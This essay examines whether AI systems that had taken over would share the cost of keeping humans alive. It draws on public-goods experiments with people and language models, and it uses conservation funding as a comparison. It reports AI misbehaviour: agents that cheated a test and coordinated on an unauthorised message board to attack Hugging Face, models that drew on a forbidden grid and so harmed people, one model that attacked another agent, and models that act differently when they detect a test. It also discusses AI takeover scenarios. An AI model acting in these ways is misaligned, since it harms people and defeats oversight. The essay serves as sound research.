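Suppose an AI values resources spent on humans a thousandth as much as resources spent on its own projects. It should spend resources on humans if the ratio is above 1,000. A single AI that ruled Earth would face the same calculation, so the number of systems sharing power matters much less for ECL than for a contract.

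ECL resembles the universalising concern that Alger and Weibull describe, but it depends on a belief about what other agents will actually do. Similar reasoning could apply among AI systems on Earth, since copies of one model might have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

The main objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is that an AI's choice doesn't cause distant agents to do anything. Whatever they decide, the AI has more for its own projects if it keeps its resources. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, would therefore reject ECL. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, treats what the action reveals about other agents as a reason to act. Forethought acknowledges that ECL depends on which theory agents accept and how closely they think their choices are linked.

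In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. Christiano thinks ECL is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to any evolved civilisation. Even if he is right, distant agents might care about happy minds in general, not the humans now alive in particular. ECL could then lead an AI to spend its resources on something else.

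### Agreements that leave humans out

AI systems that are good at making agreements could also agree to get rid of humans. In the same discussion, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the earlier comparison with colonial powers, which fought each other but still conquered other peoples. He adds that even members of the same conquistador expedition fought among themselves. To humans, rival AI systems might look like a single AI even while they fought each other, before later negotiating a peace.

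The comparison is a good reason not to count on rivalry to protect humans, but it doesn't show that rivals always unite. Colonial powers also allied with local peoples against rival colonial powers. But they depended on those allies for soldiers and knowledge of the country, and AI systems that needed no human labour would have less reason to seek human allies.

Another participant in the discussion suggests that AI systems could divide the universe among themselves, including the gains from taking apart Earth's living things, and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Someone else replies that AI systems could trade with humans too, and that it isn't clear why they would coordinate more easily with each other. One possible reason is that two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code before making a deal, which they couldn't do with a human.

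Agreement among AI systems could even endanger humans by overcoming the free-riding that would otherwise prevent an attack. Suppose an attack on humans would take 10 units of resources, and ten AI systems would each gain 2 units from it. None would attack alone, but if they split the burden equally, each would contribute 1 unit, for a net gain of 1. Systems that wanted humans to live could try to stop the deal by giving each of the ten slightly more than 1 unit to stay out. This would be worthwhile only if they valued human survival at more than 10 units in total, in addition to the resources needed to keep humans alive.

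## Experiments on giving and free-riding among people

People in laboratory experiments often contribute to a shared good even when no contract or tax makes them. If they cared only about their own earnings and reasoned perfectly, they would contribute nothing. But they usually give less as the experiment goes on, and the amount they give depends on how much each contribution is worth to the person who makes it.

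In the standard public-goods game, each of N players receives z euros and chooses how much to put into a common pot. Every euro in the pot pays m euros to each player, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives b ends up with

z − b + m × (the total in the pot).

The experimenter sets m below 1, so giving always costs the giver money, and sets N × m above 1, so the group as a whole gains.

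Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, ran this game with 5,160 students at four linked laboratories in Germany. In groups of eight, each student received €1.20 a round for ten rounds, and m was 0.25. A student who put in a euro got 25 cents back, while the group as a whole received €2. These students gave 42 per cent of their money in the first round and 13 per cent in the last. Small groups usually follow this pattern, starting between 30 and 50 per cent and then declining.

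One explanation is that many people give if others do, and cut back when they find others giving less. But people also seem to look ahead. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran a few much longer games with experienced players. Giving fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent over 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19.2 per cent over 60. It fell more slowly when more rounds remained, which learning alone would not explain.

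Humans who depended on AI systems would need food every year, so the systems would have to keep giving after a generous start. But there might be no known last round of giving, which would remove one reason to stop.

### Why large groups did not give less

Isaac, Walker and Williams mainly wanted to know whether larger groups free-ride more. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most of the students played over several days for extra course credit, and the rest played for cash in a single session. When m was 0.75, group size made no clear difference to how much people gave. When m was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10.

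Large groups in the course-credit games may have been willing to give more than was recorded, because the software counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. In the later rounds, 35 to 45 per cent of students in groups of 100 missed their turn. Three groups of 40 that played for cash gave more than the groups playing for credit.

Isaac and colleagues suggest that players may give in the hope that others will follow. For a gift of one token to pay off in the next round, the other players must give an average of

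(1 − m) ÷ (m × (N − 1))

tokens each. When m is 0.30, that is 0.78 tokens in a group of 4 but only 0.02 in a group of 100. This explains part of the pattern but not all of it, because the formula also predicts differences that the experiments did not find.

If m stays the same as the group grows, each contributed token is worth more to the group as a whole. When m is 0.30, a contributed token is worth 1.2 tokens to a group of 4 and 30 to a group of 100. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) had already found that larger groups did worse when m fell as the group grew.

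The falling return is closer to the case of AI systems that would each give up a fixed fraction of what they own. If N equal systems would each give up a fraction a, and keeping humans alive takes a fraction c of all resources, a unit spent on humans is worth

m = a ÷ (N × c)

to each system. (This treats human survival as something that grows with every unit spent, as in the laboratory game.) Dividing the same resources among more systems lowers m, while N × m stays at a ÷ c. With 1,000 systems, a concern of one part in 100 million and a cost share of a billionth, m is only 0.01.

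Weimann and colleagues tested returns almost that low. The table shows what share of their money students gave.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | Return to the whole group | First round | Last round | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | €2.00 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | €1.20 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | €2.40 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | €2.00 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
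| 100 | 4 cents | €4.00 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

The groups of 8 and the groups of 100 with a 2-cent return are the best comparison for AI systems, because each euro given was worth €2 to the whole group in both. The larger groups gave half as much on average, and less than a third as much in the last round. Dividing the same benefit among more people reduced giving, but far from completely.

Weimann and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Mancur Olson's claim that large groups are unlikely to provide a good when each contribution makes almost no difference. That is fair for the early rounds, but by the last round students with a 2-cent return were giving only 3 or 4 per cent. Isaac and colleagues also ran one cash game with 40 experienced players and a 3-cent return, and giving fell to zero by the end.

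Weimann and colleagues think people cooperate more when they can easily see that everyone would gain from it. They measure how easy this is to see by how far m exceeds 1 ÷ N, the value at which the group only breaks even. In the AI example, the gap is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, about the same as for 100 students with a 2-cent return. But a capable AI would presumably understand the benefit however small the gap, so this explanation may not apply to it.

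The percentages themselves do not apply to AI systems. A student who gives away 3 per cent of €1.20 loses less than four cents. If AI systems gave away 3 per cent of everything they owned, they would cover a cost share of a billionth 30 million times over, but a system with only slight concern for humans would never give that much. Students also come to the laboratory with habits of fairness that AI systems may not share.

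### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, theory predicts that a larger group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree and colleagues tested this with groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds. As predicted, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, contrary to the theory. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding randomness to people's choices in the model. If everyone occasionally volunteers at random, a larger group is more likely to include someone who does.

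*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. Its 648 participants, in Amsterdam and Valencia, each played once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of €5 | Volunteers at a cost of €8 | Groups with at least one volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% at €5; 41% at €8 |
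| 15 | 20% | 11% | All 12 |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | Both |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | Both |

The theory predicts that fewer than 1 per cent of people in the groups of about 100 would volunteer. It gives a 50 per cent chance that nobody would volunteer at the lower cost and an 80 per cent chance at the higher cost. About a fifth volunteered, and in the cheaper game more than 20 people paid €5 each when one volunteer would have been enough.

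There was only one group of about 100 at each cost, but with a fifth of people volunteering, a group that size would almost always have at least one volunteer. Every group of 15 also had a volunteer, but that owed more to luck. If each member volunteers 11 per cent of the time, about one such group in six will have none.

Large groups of people succeed in this game partly because people differ. A thousand AI systems trained the same way might all reach the same decision, in which case adding more would not make a volunteer more likely. If each instead decided independently at random, even a 1 per cent chance of volunteering would almost guarantee at least one volunteer.

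People who can wait to volunteer often leave it very late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for any one member to make an investment that benefited everyone. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, but two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. The rest missed the gain. If AI systems delayed similarly in providing food, the people waiting for it could die.

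Volunteers in these games also earn something for themselves, but psychologists have studied cases where only a stranger benefits. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it when they thought more bystanders were present. Each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment did not directly measure whether the victim would have been less likely to get help from a larger group.

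### When everyone must take part

Large groups do much worse when the result depends on the smallest contribution. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents times their own choice. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1.

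They ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people, and in every group the lowest choice soon fell to 1. Pairs did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7.

Like the farmers who share a riverbank, players in this game gain nothing by free-riding, but they may fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other. Suppose the others will choose either 7 or 1. A player who chooses 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and 10 cents if anyone doesn't, while choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50 per cent. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the others must be more than 95 per cent likely to do so, and in a group of 1,000, more than 99.9 per cent.

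AI systems that all wanted to preserve the atmosphere could fail to do so for the same reason, if each expected another to ruin it and therefore saw no point in holding back. They would have an advantage over these players if they could inspect each other's programs or make binding promises.

Groups can also fail to raise the fixed total they need to avoid a loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group paid less than €120 in total, its members risked losing all the money they had left.

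| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected amount kept by a student who pays nothing in a group that falls short | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | None of 10 |

A student who paid an equal share kept €20 if the group succeeded. When the risk was 90 per cent, students in the groups that failed would have been much better off if they had all paid, yet half the groups still failed. AI systems that cared only slightly about humans would have a much weaker reason to succeed, because they would keep their own resources even if humans died.

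People usually contribute considerably more when they can talk before choosing, even if what they say isn't binding. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that contributions also rise when players can pay to fine those who gave little.

### Giving to someone outside the group

Experimenters can measure crowding out by taking a dollar from a donor and giving it to the donor's cause. A pure altruist would give a dollar less, while someone who also gets a warm glow from giving would cut their gift by less than a dollar.

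Andreoni measured a cut of 71.5 cents in 1993, which suggested a mixture of the two motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that later experiments had mixed results. One attempt to repeat Andreoni's study found a cut of a full dollar, and another experiment found either a full dollar or no cut, depending on how the researchers described the tax.

To separate the motives, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The students could give money for books, which the Red Cross would deliver to the child. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and students knew that nobody else would give the child books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts, and the experimenters carried out one of them. Students gave an average of $20.82 from an endowment of $40 or $46.

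In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 while the student's own money fell by $6. Students cut their gifts by 97 cents for each dollar moved, close to what pure altruism predicts. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34 instead, students cut their gifts by only 82 cents per dollar. The theory of mixed motives predicts this weaker response. The evidence for the difference is only moderate, since one that large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

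The researchers also estimated each student's motives. About 44 per cent were pure altruists, 39 per cent had mixed motives and 9 per cent gave only for warm glow. The researchers could not estimate the remaining students' motives from their choices.

This experiment is closer to the AI case than most laboratory games, because the benefit goes to someone outside the experiment who can't give anything back. But each student was the only person who could add to the foundation's gift, so the experiment measured motives and did not test whether many donors would each leave the giving to the others.

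The estimates can still illustrate how such motives would affect giving by AI systems. In the earlier example, 1,000 equal systems are each willing to spend one part in 100 million of their wealth on humans, who need a billionth of all resources. When the researchers fitted one set of preferences to all the students, warm glow made up about 3.4 per cent of their generosity. If every AI system had that mixture of motives, together they would provide only about 35 per cent of what humans needed.

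The result changes if the systems differ as much as the students did. Warm glow made up 21 per cent of generosity when averaged over individual students, because a few students cared about little else. AI systems that varied in the same way would provide about twice what humans needed. The pure altruists among them would give nothing, and most of the resources would come from a minority that gave regardless of what the others gave. Systems trained in similar ways might not include such a minority.

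## Experiments with AI models

AI models often share costs more reliably than people do in the same laboratory games, but some also pay when paying achieves nothing. Their payments are therefore weak evidence that they care about what the money protects.

### Paying a fair share, needed or not

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models a game that Milinski and colleagues had given to students. Six players start with 40 units each and risk losing whatever they keep unless the group pays in 120 units over ten rounds. An equal share is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

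The researchers ran groups of six copies of one model at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty. They also had single copies play with five simple programs that always paid 4 units or never paid. The table shows how often groups of copies reached the target, and the average number of units a player paid in three situations.

| Model | Groups of copies that reached 120 | Paid among copies when there was no risk | Paid beside partners who always paid 4 | Paid beside partners who never paid |
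|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 20.4 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 32.9 | 30.7 |

Students did worse as the risk fell, but four of the models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. Those payments protected nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain them. The models seem to have a habit of splitting a target equally.

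Instructions can easily override the habit of paying an equal share in some models. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing in the game without risk, although Grok still paid nearly 37 units. If more powerful systems kept the habit, it would help humans, because a thousand systems each paying an equal share would cover the whole cost without any agreement.

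The partners who always paid 4 reached the target without the model's help, so playing with them was a rough test of the model's motives. With these partners, GPT-5.6 Luna paid less than a quarter of an equal share and Gemini about half. Qwen and Grok kept paying after the group had reached the target, as a warm-glow giver would, but they may have lost count, because the game didn't display the running total. The players were also protecting their own money, which AI systems paying for human survival would not be doing.

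### One partner who drops out

Qwen's groups almost always failed because most copies contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when Qwen replaced one of the copies. Groups of Claude or Grok could still reach the target with one Qwen copy because they contributed more than they needed to.

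AI systems that shared the cost of keeping humans alive could overpay slightly for the same reason. If 1,000 equal systems each paid a tenth more than an equal share, up to 90 could drop out and the rest would still cover the cost. If an equal share were a billionth of each system's holdings, the extra would be a ten-billionth. But each system would then have a reason to drop out, since the others could manage without it.

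### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents based on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into computer code. In half the requests they told the model to put the group first, and in the other half they told it to put itself first.

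The researchers then simulated 512 users who each ran one of these strategies and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows how well the groups did after many rounds of copying, where 0 per cent is the worst possible result and 100 per cent the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good in which every payment counts | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold good that half the group must pay for | 57% | 23% |
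| Shared resource that overuse destroys | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the groups of 64. Small groups do better partly because some of them contain only cooperative strategies, and other users copy those strategies when they see them succeed. If half of all users chose cooperative strategies, about one in 16 groups of four would be fully cooperative, but almost no groups of 64 would be. In the first game, contributing also became less rewarding as groups grew, because each unit contributed returned 2 units split among the whole group. Each member received half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64.

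These results are a reason to worry about cooperation that requires a large sacrifice. A cooperative player gave up a large part of what it could earn in each round, whereas an AI with slight concern for humans would give up perhaps a billionth. Under the simulation's copying rule, a difference that small would barely change the chance of copying. The simulation therefore doesn't contradict Greenblatt's view that caring slightly about humans puts an AI at almost no disadvantage.

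Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation but kept every group at six players. When the whole population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when every model was equally common. With 30 players mixed at random into groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. So a larger population doesn't necessarily reward free-riding if the groups contributing to a shared target stay small.

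### Differences between developers

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time.

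The models also differed in how much they cooperated once cooperation could no longer bring any future benefit. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. An AI that had taken over would be in much the same position as a player in the last round, because humans could no longer reward or punish it. Claude's behaviour is therefore more encouraging, though Affonso can't rule out that Claude doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

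Earlier research suggested that models trained to reason at length are more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Four ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none free-rode. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and five or fewer 69 per cent of the time.

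Later evidence casts doubt on a general link between reasoning and free-riding. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. Even in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the average contribution of the reasoning model o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But the researchers ran the high setting only once, and in that run the model gave five tokens or fewer about 30 per cent of the time.

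In the same experiment, players could join a group whose members could reward or fine each other. People in the original version issued 1.66 fines for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it fined. If AI systems were similarly reluctant to punish, they would find it harder to deter attacks on humans.

Unlike people, models do not always become less willing to give over time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. At every size, contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, and the models didn't cut their giving in the last round. Steady giving would suit humans who needed food every year. However, Teo thinks giving was steady because the models settled on a level at the start and didn't revise it, so they might also fail to give more when humans needed more.

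Models have had more trouble sharing a resource that they can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of agents share such a resource. Even the best model's groups kept it from running out in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and talking to each other was key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version in which agents are told that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Because this gives them the universalising argument, restraint in that version wouldn't show that models would think of the argument themselves.

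### How models weigh harm to humans

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes an experiment in which humans were not among the players. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions said that using the grid was forbidden and directly harmed humans.

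The 11 models tested differed widely in how often they used the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never did. When power was scarce, the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 31 times per run, out of at most 52 turns between them. They still used it about 20 times when they had enough power to survive without it, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation.

Agents of every model almost never gave power to each other. Those that left the grid alone survived only about half the time, although all could have survived by sharing. They behaved like an AI that follows a rule against harming humans but does nothing to keep them alive. They may also have left the grid alone simply because the instructions prohibited using it, and nobody would be giving AI systems such instructions after a takeover.

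The models' behaviour was easy to change. When power was scarce, adding messages describing guilt after each use of the grid cut the rate at which Gemini 2.0 Flash used it from 69 to 15 per cent.

A model can also avoid harming people only because it avoids anything that looks like harm. *ManagerBench* (2025) checks for this by giving models a goal that they can reach only by causing harm, to people in some scenarios and to inanimate objects in others. Most models either put the goal ahead of human safety or gave up the goal to protect objects for no good reason. A model that refuses in both kinds of scenario hasn't shown particular concern for humans.

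In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between possible outcomes and checked whether their answers fit a single consistent set of preferences. More capable models were more consistent. This matters because an AI with consistent preferences would have a definite limit on what it would give up for humans.

Consistency alone doesn't show how high that limit is or whether it grows with the AI's wealth. To find out, researchers could ask a model to choose between human survival and a billionth of its resources, then repeat the question with the model's total resources a thousand times larger. A model that would give up a fixed fraction would answer the same way both times, while one that valued every extra unit equally might change its answer.

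Models' answers also don't reliably predict their actions. Huynh and colleagues asked their players which of two strategies had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers as the risk changed, but kept paying almost the same amount.

### An experiment that would test the question directly

In none of these experiments can several AI agents share the burden of protecting humans who can give them nothing in return. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) comes close in that its AI agents were slower and less likely to help a "victim" when more bystanders were present. But the researchers built those agents to imitate people, so the result is weak evidence of how AI models behave by default.

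A better experiment would give agents resources for a task of their own and let them use some of them to keep a group of people supplied. Suppose the agents have a million units in total, the people need 1,000, and a model would give up 1 per cent of what it has.

| Number of agents | Units each agent has | Most each would give | Equal share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
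| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

A single agent would pay the whole cost. In a group of ten, any one agent could just afford to pay it alone. In a group of 100, no agent would pay the whole cost, although each would be willing to pay its share. If single agents nearly always helped and groups of 100 did not, that would be direct evidence that dividing power endangers humans.

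Researchers could then vary how much another helper gave, to separate pure altruism from warm glow. They could also mix models from different developers, and replace the people with objects to check whether the agents cared about humans in particular. They could pass the agents' payments to a charity so that the agents' choices had real consequences.

### Coordination outside the laboratory

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Greenblatt, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR figures reported in noze's *The METR investigation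 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents from one developer can organise themselves even when the developer intends to keep them apart. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours. Most could then have free-ridden by leaving further work to a few, but hundreds took part in what followed. Helping probably required little sacrifice, because they all had the same test to pass.

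The incident is not evidence that models from different developers would cooperate as easily, or that agents with different goals would cooperate. It also provides no evidence about concern for humans, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. The figures don't show why the other 500 did not join the attack.

Copies of one model can also coordinate with little negotiation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of 24 copies try to agree on one name from a list of ten. They agreed quickly, largely because they all favoured the same names from the start. When each copy saw the list in a different order, copies of seven of the eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and copies of the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

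Such shared habits help when every agent must make the same choice, such as not polluting the atmosphere. They are less useful for choosing one system to pay, because that system must act differently from the rest.

### How far the results carry

Small changes to a test can alter the results. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. That was unusual, since changing the presentation without changing the information had an effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Substantive changes, such as a different persona or a moral description of the options, had an effect in 56 of 111.

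Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents ran short of the energy they needed to survive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages appear to represent five out of six trials and one out of six, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt. Still, if telling a model that it is in a game can change its behaviour, the model may also behave differently when it infers this itself.

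Many models have been trained on descriptions of the classic experiments and may repeat the published results. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In a changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer correctly. A model that repeats known results in a familiar game might act quite differently when real resources are at stake.

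Records of agents' actions can also be unreliable. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined after the Hugging Face incident were spoofed.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over a similar series of releases. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so part of OpenAI's fall may reflect model size. People designed each of these models, but AI systems that redesigned themselves could change much more, and could decide whether to keep any concern for humans that their developers had given them.

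## Conservation of species as a comparison

Humans control the land and water that other species need, much as AI systems that had taken over would control what humans need. Many people would be sorry if the Javan rhinoceros died out, although few of them will ever see one. Its survival is therefore a moral public good, and each government has a reason to let others pay for it.

### What saving species would cost

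McCarthy and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, made the first estimate of what it would cost to save the world's threatened species. They asked experts on 211 threatened bird species how much money it would take to move each one down one category of extinction risk within ten years, and used a statistical model to extend the answers to 1,115 threatened bird species. The median cost per species was $848,000 a year, with a range of $38,700 to about $9 million. They estimated the total for threatened species of every kind at $3.41 billion to $4.76 billion a year.

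Protecting the places where species live costs far more. McCarthy and colleagues estimated $76.1 billion a year for all important sites on land, and about $78.1 billion for species and sites together. Most of this would pay for land. Of the $65.1 billion for bird sites alone, $50.7 billion would go toward buying land or compensating the people who would otherwise farm it.

Governments have since set larger goals. In the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022, they agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030 and to raise at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity from all sources. According to allAfrica's *International Funding for 30x30 Biodiversity Target Falls Billions Short of Global Goals*, the protected areas alone would probably cost $103 billion to $178 billion a year, but the world now spends only about $24 billion a year on them.

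### What the world spends

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world spent between $74.9 billion and $92.4 billion a year on biodiversity from 2023 to 2025, as WAM's *Biodiversity finance reached USD 92.4 billion in 2025* (2026) reports. That is about $10 a year per person. Prices have risen since 2012, and the OECD's total covers much more than threatened species and protected areas, so this spending may not cover the full cost estimated in 2012, even though it looks large enough.

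The table compares these sums with world output, which was about $75 trillion in 2012 and is about $110 trillion a year now.

| | Amount per year | Share of world output | Multiple of a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of saving all threatened species (2012) | $3.4–4.8 billion | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 22,000 | 45,000–63,000 |
| Cost of saving species and sites (2012) | $78 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
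| Current spending | $75–92 billion | 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,500 | 700,000–800,000 |
| Target for 2030 | $200 billion | 1 in 550 | 1.8 million |

Christiano thought humans would easily give a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Humans therefore spend several hundred times that share on conservation, which is only a little below the thousandth that Greenblatt counts as a strong motivation.

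If AI systems spent the same share of their income on humans, they could keep everyone at today's level of consumption only once their output reached 1,200 to 1,500 times the world's output today. Soon after a takeover, their spending would fall far short of what was needed.

### Who pays

About two thirds of conservation money comes from governments spending inside their own countries, where their citizens get much of the benefit. Private finance adds $12.9 billion a year. Public aid for biodiversity in other countries comes to $16.1 billion. This aid is the part most like AI systems paying for humans, because the donors are paying for something far away that they may never use. That aid is still about 150,000 times a billionth of world output.

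By the OECD's figures, this aid rose by 94 per cent between 2018–20 and 2023–24. The 2022 agreement set a target for developed countries to send developing countries $20 billion a year by 2025 and $30 billion by 2030. Financial Express' *UN biodiversity summit* cites $19 billion for 2024, so the $20 billion target was within reach. The $200 billion target, which doesn't specify who must pay, is less than half met. The $20 billion target may have come closer partly because it was much smaller, but it also helps that it specifies who must pay.

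At COP17, the biodiversity summit that ended in Armenia on 31 October 2026, nearly 200 countries accepted that nature needs more money but couldn't agree on who should provide it, according to Digi24's *Cine plătește pentru salvarea naturii?* Developed countries wanted more countries to become donors, while developing countries pointed to what rich countries had already promised. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that the compromise allows new donors only if they expressly consent. Governments, investors and charities announced a little over $1.8 billion in new finance during the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*.

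The Cali Fund is conservation's closest test of purely voluntary payment. It asks companies that use genetic data from nature, for example to develop drugs, to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Companies can use the data whether or not they pay. The fund aims to raise at least $1 billion a year, but by the end of COP17 it had pledges of $10,000, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*. A shortfall this large looks like free-riding, though some companies may be waiting for governments to finish the fund's rules. The shortfall is weaker evidence about AI systems that care slightly about humans, because companies may not care about biodiversity at all.

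### What the spending has achieved

Conservation spending has saved species. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, looked for birds and mammals that would have died out in the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They drew up a list of candidates and asked about 50 specialists to estimate the probability for each species independently, then discuss the results and revise their estimates. The researchers concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. The lower numbers count species with at least a 90 per cent chance of having died out without conservation, and the higher numbers count those with more than a 50 per cent chance.

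Ten birds and five mammals died out or probably died out in the same period, so without conservation the number would have been about three to four times as high. The specialists all co-wrote the study, and many work in conservation, which may have led them to overestimate its effect. But *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* argues that the count of species saved is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out species that conservationists helped before they came close to extinction.

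In *Reductions in global biodiversity loss predicted from conservation spending*, Waldron, Miller and colleagues (2017) compared conservation spending in 109 countries with later changes in the extinction risk of each country's birds and mammals. They estimated that spending reduced losses by 29 per cent in the median country between 1996 and 2008. Dunning, in *Global biodiversity conservation does save species, but could be done smarter*, puts that spending at 14.4 billion international dollars (a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries) over roughly a decade.

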